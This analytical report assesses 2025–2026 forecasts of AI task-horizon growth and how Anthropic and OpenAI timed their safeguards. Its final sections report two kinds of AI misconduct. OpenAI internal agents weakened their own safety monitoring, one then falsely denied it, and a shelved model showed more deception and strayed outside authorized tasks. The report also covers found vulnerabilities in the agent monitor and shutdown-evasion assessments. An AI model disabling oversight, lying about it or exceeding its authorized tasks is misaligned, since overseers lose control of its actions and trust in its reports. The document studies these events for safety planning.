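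The seven-month doubling rate predicted horizons well for most of 2025. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* finds that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached their horizons only one to three months ahead of METR's predicted curve, though GPT-5 was almost five months ahead when measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.5, released five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was 1.2 doublings ahead, or almost nine months. By GPT-6 Astra, the error had grown to 2.9 doublings. At seven months per doubling, horizons would not have reached 40 hours until May 2028.

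Forecasts using the four-month rate were never off by more than about one doubling. In March 2025 that rate was based on only a handful of models, so few planners would have made it their central case. But the evidence for it grew during the year, and METR (2025) wrote in its June to August progress report that capabilities may have recently advanced faster than the long-term trend.

A commenter in tdo's thread predicted that models would fall behind even the seven-month trend before they could do tasks of 8 to 16 hours, but Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours when that trend implied 2.6 hours.

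### Forecasts of an earlier acceleration

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, came with a horizon curve on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. After METR measured GPT-5 that August, another commenter in tdo's thread read the curve as showing a horizon of four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. The commenter considered GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against the curve. The best 80% horizon METR had published by the end of the year was 32 minutes, 2.9 doublings short of four hours.

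The scenario's error looks smaller when measured in months. An April 2026 model had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, according to Malo and colleagues. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is the usual four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, it is 7 to 10 hours. Models therefore probably passed an 80% horizon of four hours between April and September 2026, four to nine months later than the scenario predicted.

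Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, replied in the thread that it was reasonable to judge the scenario by its curve. But the curve was a simplified version of the authors' forecasting model, and Lifland argued that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the model's central path. The model contained a mistake in how it handled AI speeding up research. Correcting it made the central path fit past horizons much better but fit GPT-5's horizon slightly worse.

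Horizons lengthened later than *AI 2027* forecast, but the faster AI research it expected them to lead to seems to have come early. Mowshowitz places METR's October 2026 finding, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. An accurate horizon forecast could therefore still give the wrong date for a safeguard that depends on AI speeding up AI research, so a planner needs evidence about the research itself.

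Ryan Greenblatt's August 2025 account of the year's progress contains two forecasts. One was that expanding reinforcement learning could make horizons grow very fast, perhaps bringing the 50% horizon to eight hours by that August. Greenblatt had earlier found the case for this reasonably compelling. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short, and no published horizon passed eight hours until Opus 4.6, six months later.

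Greenblatt then forecast slower growth, with horizons doubling every 170 days for about two years and reaching two working weeks around the start of 2028. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, that rate gives 4.8 hours in February 2026 and 12 hours in September. Opus 4.6 was 1.3 doublings above this forecast, and GPT-6 Astra was 1.8 doublings above it, which put it ten months early. At today's rate, horizons will reach two working weeks in January 2027.

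The slower forecast was a sensible response to GPT-5. Greenblatt also cut his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. But faster growth did come, about half a year later than predicted. An organization that postponed a safeguard because GPT-5 was disappointing would have done so a few months before Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

### METR's upper limits for OpenAI's next models

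METR's evaluations of GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November most closely resemble the planner's problem, because METR used the trend to judge whether a danger could arise before the next check. It considered whether AI might make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and whether agents might acquire resources and keep them while evading shutdown. Either could happen inside OpenAI before a release, so METR had to estimate what OpenAI's *next* models could do.

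For GPT-5, METR concluded that further incremental development was very unlikely to bring about either danger without a dramatic break in the trend. The November report extended the assessment by six months and gave an upper limit for the horizon, which METR calculated as follows:

1. Resample the data many times. Each resample gives one growth rate for OpenAI's models and one horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
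2. Project each horizon forward at its growth rate, starting 60 days before the model's release, because OpenAI might already have been using something similar internally.
3. For each future date, take the 97.5th percentile of the projections.

METR's worst case was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and it thought most other extrapolations would stay below 20 hours. To reach the worst case from the model's central estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, the horizon would have to double about every three months. A year later, the central estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months, so ordinary growth is now nearly as fast as in METR's worst case.

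#### Why 20 hours seemed safe

Agents with a 20-hour horizon would still fail at least half the time on longer tasks, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. METR expected their 80% horizons to be about a quarter as long, so they would also fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks. METR thought making researchers ten times as fast would require almost fully automating engineering, because checking and understanding an agent's code can take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it.

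METR also expected agents to do worse outside the test suite. Earlier agents could solve hour-long programming problems but still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. When 50% horizons were about an hour, METR's trial with experienced open-source developers found little or no productivity gain.

The argument also relied on OpenAI, which told METR that the model's measured abilities were consistent with the growth in training compute and shared confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour figure. METR did not independently verify what OpenAI told it. An outside planner who uses the same method lacks these assurances and so needs a wider margin.

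#### What METR measured by April 2026

GPT-5.3-Codex, which METR measured in February, stayed well within the limit. Aigazine reports that its horizon was about 6.5 hours, one doubling below the worst case. This only partly tests the forecast for OpenAI. METR's chart also includes GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 (added on April 10), but it has no horizon for the later GPT-5.5.

Other developers' models came closer to the limit than GPT-5.3-Codex did. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours, above the limit two months early, then corrected it to 12 hours, just below the limit. The highest figure in METR's data is 17.4 hours, for the April 2026 model with the 3.1-hour 80% horizon. That is 0.4 doublings above the worst case but still under 20 hours, so the figures for all of OpenAI's models on the chart are also under 20 hours.

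METR had made no claim about other developers, so this doesn't count against its forecast. But it matters to a firm that can buy agents from any developer, because the firm needs an upper limit on the task horizon of the best model available. A growth rate based on OpenAI's models alone would have made that limit too low.

The change of task suite could reverse even this result. If the limit rose by as much as GPT-5's horizon did, it would be almost 21 hours, and no published horizon would have exceeded it. The old suite could hardly have tested the limit. METR calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any agent had achieved on each task, and it was only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without seven tasks that METR considered faulty. Before relying on a test for a warning, a planner should check that it can measure horizons as long as the limit.

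Nothing suggests that AI was making OpenAI's researchers ten times as fast by that spring. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic in October is weak support for this, because it concerns another company and the speed of progress rather than researchers' productivity. The breach of Hugging Face's systems came to light in July, after the six months had ended. METR's conclusion would not have covered it anyway, because the report did not assess the model's alignment or potential for misuse.

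In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR now proposes to study these risks more directly by examining whether a developer's internal agents could get away with serious harm and how much AI is speeding up capability growth inside the company.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast what the best model's 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. The best model in January had a horizon of about five hours, and growth since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because recent growth might have been faster, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

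Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later, with a horizon of about 12 hours. On March 5, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them. Cotra cited the new measurement, as well as agents that had written a C compiler and ported a large game to a new system. Both projects were precisely specified and would take a person weeks or months.

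GPT-6 Astra reached the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast in September, with more than three months of the year left. Steady growth toward the forecast's median would have put horizons at about 16 hours by then, so the forecast was 1.3 doublings, or eight months, behind. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be near 79 hours at the end of December. The January median would then be 1.7 doublings too low. The revised guess of 100 hours, prompted by one surprising model, would correct most of that error but be at least 0.3 doublings too high.

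### A test on models left out of the fit

Malo and colleagues avoided the change of suite by using only Time Horizon 1.1. They fitted a trend to frontier models released in 2023 and 2024 and used it to predict the horizons of later ones. All eight later models had longer horizons than predicted. The median model's horizon was 3.6 times the prediction, an error of 1.8 doublings.

This is good evidence that growth changed in 2025, but weaker as a test of forecasting. The researchers already knew the outcomes when they chose where to divide the data. The eight models were also tested on the same tasks and come from the same period of fast growth, so their results don't count as eight independent forecasting failures.

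The paper also contains a genuine forecast. Using models released up to April 2026, Malo and colleagues estimated that horizons would reach a 40-hour work week around December 2026 if growth since 2023 continued, or in November 2027 at the slower rate since 2019. METR's update a month later showed that a September model had already reached that length. The faster projection was three months late, and the slower one was 14 months late.

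### Do the errors run in one direction?

| Forecast | Method | Predicted 50% horizon | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Trend since 2019 (7 months) | 5.3 hours in September 2026 | 40 hours | 2.9 doublings too low (20 months) |
| METR, March 2025 | Possible recent trend (4 months) | 21 hours in September 2026 | 40 hours | 0.9 too low (4 months) |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Ever shorter doublings | 4 hours at 80% success by end of 2025 | 32 minutes | 2.9 too high (4 to 9 months) |
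| Case for a fast 2025, early 2025 | Argument from reinforcement learning | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.8 too high (6 months) |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Judgment (170 days) | 12 hours in September 2026 | 40 hours | 1.8 too low (10 months) |
| METR, November 2025 | 97.5th percentile, OpenAI only | At most 13.4 hours by April 2026 | 6.5 hours (GPT-5.3-Codex) | None for that model |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Trend plus judgment | 16 hours in September 2026, on the way to 24 | 40 hours | 1.3 too low (8 months) |
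| Malo and colleagues, October 2026 | Trend since 2023 (129 days) | 40 hours in December 2026 | 40 hours in September | 0.7 too low (3 months) |

Every central forecast based on past growth was too low, while the two based on the assumption that growth would soon accelerate were too high. The low forecasts would have been worse for a safeguard planner, because following them would have meant starting late.

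All the low forecasts missed the same acceleration, so they are closer to one error than to five independent ones. They don't show that trend forecasts are always too low. A line fitted to several years of data adjusts slowly to any change in growth, so its forecasts would be too high if growth slowed down.

Five of the eight comparisons also depend on one measurement, GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon. If its true horizon were 20 hours, the four-month rate would have been almost exactly right and Malo and colleagues' projection slightly too high. METR's seven-month trend, Greenblatt's forecast and Cotra's forecast would still have been too low.

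The outcomes in early 2026 are even less certain because METR's older task suites were nearly saturated. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that Greenblatt's error that February could be anywhere from 0.1 to 3.8 doublings, though always in the same direction. Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans matter less, because they mostly affect the forecast and the outcome alike.

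### Were the stated ranges wide enough?

Few of these forecasts included a range. The range between Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles should contain the outcome 60% of the time, and horizons are on course to finish the year well above it. GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon did not exceed METR's upper limit.

It is too early to check the forecast by Malo and colleagues, who expect horizons to reach a work month of 167 hours between April 2027 and February 2028. If horizons keep growing at today's rate from GPT-6 Astra's, they will reach that length in late April 2027, at the very start of the range. The range accounts for the effect of choosing different models, but not different tasks.

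METR's confidence interval for growth since 2023 also proved slightly too narrow as a forecast. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time between 107 and 161 days. From Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra, the horizon doubled about every 101 days, though the two measurements come from different task suites.

Four cases are too few to measure how reliable such ranges are. But in every case where the range failed or is close to failing, growth was faster than expected, so a planner has more reason to extend the early end of a range than the late end.

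### How far ahead the trend was useful

The seven-month doubling trend, projected from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stayed within about 0.7 doublings of measured horizons for nine months, then fell 1.2 doublings below the horizon of Opus 4.5. More recent doubling times held up better. METR's January 2026 estimates of 131 and 89 days, projected from Opus 4.5, give horizons of 25 and 53 hours for September 2026. After almost ten months, the first forecast is 0.7 doublings too low and the second is 0.4 too high. The 135-day doubling time that Greenblatt measured for 2025 would have given a forecast 1.1 doublings too low after 13 months.

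A planner who used the newest rate could therefore have expected a forecast to be off by up to about one doubling over a year, roughly the gap between the 64-hour and 128-hour lines in the model rule.

For example, suppose an organization in March 2025 wanted a safeguard ready before horizons reached eight hours, and the safeguard would take nine months to build. If the organization had assumed that horizons double every seven months, it would have expected them to reach eight hours in January 2027. It would then have started work in April 2026, more than two months after Opus 4.6 passed the threshold. If it had assumed a doubling every four months, it would have had the safeguard ready in late March 2026, seven weeks late. If it had also allowed a margin of one doubling, it would have aimed for four hours, started immediately, and finished in December 2025, about seven weeks before Opus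 4.6 came out.

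## How companies' safeguard decisions compared with their thresholds

Public records show how Anthropic and OpenAI timed safeguards between May 2025 and November 2026. In the four cases below, neither company publicly used a horizon trend to set a date. They acted because they could not rule out a danger, because a model behaved badly, or because they wanted more time for security work.

### Anthropic's 2-to-8-hour checkpoint

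A planner could have used METR's trend to forecast when a model would reach Anthropic's checkpoint for software tasks of two to eight hours. When METR published the trend in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50-minute horizon was 1.3 doublings short of two hours. An Anthropic model would therefore reach the lower end of the checkpoint in July 2025 if the horizon doubled every four months, or in November if it doubled every seven.

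Anthropic strengthened its protection of model weights when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical background make biological or chemical weapons, though it had not established that the model could. For that threshold, Anthropic's policy required stronger protection of weights and filters that block dangerous answers. The checkpoint called for the same protection of weights but was not the reason for the change.

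Anthropic therefore protected its model weights before its models reached the checkpoint, at least on METR's scale. Claude Opus 4.5 was well past two hours at 50% success in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 was past eight hours in February 2026. At 80% success, Opus 4.6 was still short of two hours, and the April 2026 model with METR's highest horizon reached only 3.1 hours. Anthropic never specified a success rate for the checkpoint, so nobody outside the company can date the crossing more precisely. A horizon forecast would have given a reasonable deadline for the security work, but the biological threshold had already required that work sooner.

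The filters took much longer to cover everything. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed it earlier, according to a security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). After disclosing the gap, the company raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than low.

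Eleven months is longer than the whole nine-month project in the earlier worked example. An organization that records a safeguard as finished on its launch day can therefore badly misjudge its own build time. It should instead use the day someone confirmed that the safeguard covers all the intended traffic.

### Had the pace of Anthropic's research doubled?

After the checkpoint, Anthropic had to judge more directly how close its models were to automating research. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It based this partly on a survey about how its staff used Opus 4.6.

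METR (2026) reviewed this argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. The survey had too few participants, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, before automating it completely. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields. In an updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR again found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

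Horizon measurements played a small supporting role that spring. In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed its horizon estimates for several Claude models among the public evidence. METR had not collected them for the review, but they informed its impression of what recent models could do and how often they cheated.

#### What Anthropic reported in August

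Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, a model can cross the threshold for automated research if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. The company's next assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out on August 14 and covered models up to July 15. It included Model 2, an internal model the company doesn't plan to release, which would therefore not appear on a public horizon chart.

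Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products. Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, but the same security blogger noticed that it was less confident than in February because its best task-based tests had saturated. The tests most like a horizon measurement had therefore stopped being informative just as models approached the threshold.

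Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the report, which METR could read, had a central estimate just below the threshold of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that exceeding a factor of 2 overall "seems plausible". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

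#### METR's eleven weeks at the company

METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger investigation that ran from August 12 to October 29. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyze data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

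METR learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which let it place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. It did not ask to run the unreleased models itself.

The investigation went much deeper than METR's usual pre-release checks. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background information about trends and on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access.

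#### How METR arrived at 1.9

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understate what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

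The estimated speedup also depends on the start date chosen for the faster period. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that when Anthropic measured Claude Mythos Preview in April, its index had risen 1.86 times as fast since Opus 4.5 as before, but 4.28 times as fast since Opus 4.6. The second figure depends on a single jump of about eight points in two months. Mowshowitz points out that the unreleased models undermine the argument, possible from public models alone, that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and growth then returned to normal. Mowshowitz adds that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

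METR's overall judgment that the pace had about doubled also relied on non-public evidence, and not everyone on the team agreed with that judgment. METR is less certain how far the result applies to open-ended work, where benchmarks provide little information.

#### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration applies only to October 2026. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to program, and now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

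Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate AI's effect from code output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed with these assumptions. The assumption about conciseness is weak because agents often write more code than a person would for the same job.

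Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's result to estimate how much more productive researchers must become for the pace of AI progress to double. Capabilities depend on training compute and on better algorithms. If the growth of training compute hasn't sped up, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor increases, it has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

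Anthropic's staff reported a similar number in informal Slack polls in October. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR considered this very loose evidence, since people voted with emoji reactions.

The main objection to the 80% figure concerns the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power too. Tadepalli uses a model in which the rate of software progress is

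$$\text{progress} \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

where *L* is research labor and *C* is computing power for research. To make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast through labor alone, labor would have to increase 5.3-fold. If computing power for research grows as well, an increase of 2.5 times in each is enough. Tadepalli concludes that counting this growth brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

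The objection is consistent with METR's finding on training compute, because experiments and final training runs can use separate amounts of computing power. Data on how Anthropic divided its compute might have helped, but midway through the investigation the company dropped a planned check of the split between capabilities and safety. Even if Tadepalli is right, this has little effect on Anthropic's threshold, because the policy only requires AI to be a plausible cause.

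#### The redactions and Anthropic's position

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check that conclusion, which is a serious problem for anyone choosing a fast scenario to calculate lead time.

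METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk and to describe where a redaction affected them. Anthropic said the redacted details "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched McCandlish's own, and that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive. The explanation is plausible, since a rival could learn from data on which methods worked. But Anthropic also benefits if no outsider can dispute how it interprets its own threshold. METR disclosed that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

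#### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that the July 15 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence, concluded in November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. In the same week as METR's review, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

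Anthropic's and METR's positions are closer than they look because they use different baselines. In August, Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI. METR compared the overall pace with the pace before October 2025. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounts for a factor of only about 1.7, so Anthropic's public statement could be correct even if the overall pace had roughly doubled, but Anthropic's threshold depends on the overall pace.

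METR's ratio of 1.9 also doesn't quite match Anthropic's threshold, because the two use different baselines. Anthropic's policy requires double the *fastest* sustained rate from before AI contributed much, while METR used an average over 19 months. If Anthropic's fastest earlier stretch was 10% above that average, the ratio falls to 1.7. A slow period just before October 2025 would also make the later growth look larger than it was. METR's "plausible" fits the public evidence better than a definite yes or no.

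Anthropic could have avoided much of the dispute by setting an earlier threshold for action, like the 64-hour one in the model rule. A threshold of 1.5 times the old pace would have triggered action in April, when Anthropic's index first showed 1.86. Instead, METR's verdict on the July 15 models arrived 16 weeks after that date, about one doubling of the task horizon.

### The six-week delay before Anthropic's next model

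According to Brinsa, in September 2026 Dario Amodei named AI's growing role in building its own successors as a leading concern and called on the industry to slow down. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced the six-week delay for security and alignment work, which moved pretraining to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

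The announcement came less than four weeks after METR's assessment, but Amodei did not attribute it to crossing a threshold, and the stated reasons did not include task horizons.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project (2026) modeled the six-week training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. A small effect makes sense if most of the progress comes from research that continues during the delay. The delay also applies only to Anthropic.

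The six weeks can still be useful to Anthropic, because they give it more time to secure this particular model's weights before the model exists. A firm building defenses against dangerous AI in general gains almost nothing from them. If its safeguard takes three months to build, it should start on the same day as before.

### OpenAI's shelved model and weakened monitoring

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

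OpenAI's High and Critical levels describe what a model can do, so they didn't cover the problem here, which was how the model behaved. A horizon measurement probably wouldn't have revealed it either. OpenAI found the problem by testing for it directly, early enough to hold back the release.

The second OpenAI case involved agents already working inside the company. In October, OpenAI described two recent incidents in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News (2026) in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the cause might be harmless over-persistence, in which an agent pushes too hard to finish its task, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

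Task length did not predict this either, because a person can often change a monitoring setting in a few minutes. The agents needed access to the monitoring and a tendency to overstep their instructions. An organization can remove that access at any time, whatever the agents' task horizon.

OpenAI already had some warning that its monitoring was weak. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in the version used up to July 21. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this. Public accounts don't show whether any of the vulnerabilities contributed to the October incidents.

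### How often a horizon trend mattered

None of the public decisions in these four cases was timed using a horizon trend. Task length defined the threshold at the 2-to-8-hour checkpoint, but a biological risk determined when the safeguard was introduced. METR used horizons to support its view of Opus 4.6, much as an on-trend horizon had helped it judge GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be low-risk in November 2025. The published reasons for the training delay, the shelved model and OpenAI's response to the weakened monitoring do not include horizons.

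The dispute over Anthropic's research pace depended on a trend in a benchmark index rather than in task horizons. The index could still show progress after Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, and it measured the change of pace that the threshold concerns.

Four cases from two developers are too few to show how often companies use horizon forecasts. They are also not typical, because they became public when something went wrong or people disagreed. If a company used a forecast to finish a safeguard on time, outsiders would probably never hear of it. Published accounts usually give the date a safeguard took effect but not when work on it began, so outsiders cannot compare how long it took to build with how much warning the company had.

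Much of what outsiders know comes from voluntary disclosure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with revealing many things it did not have to, some of them alarming. But the best evidence of whether Anthropic plans ahead remains private. METR saw the company's forecasts for a future model, and Anthropic redacted the details.
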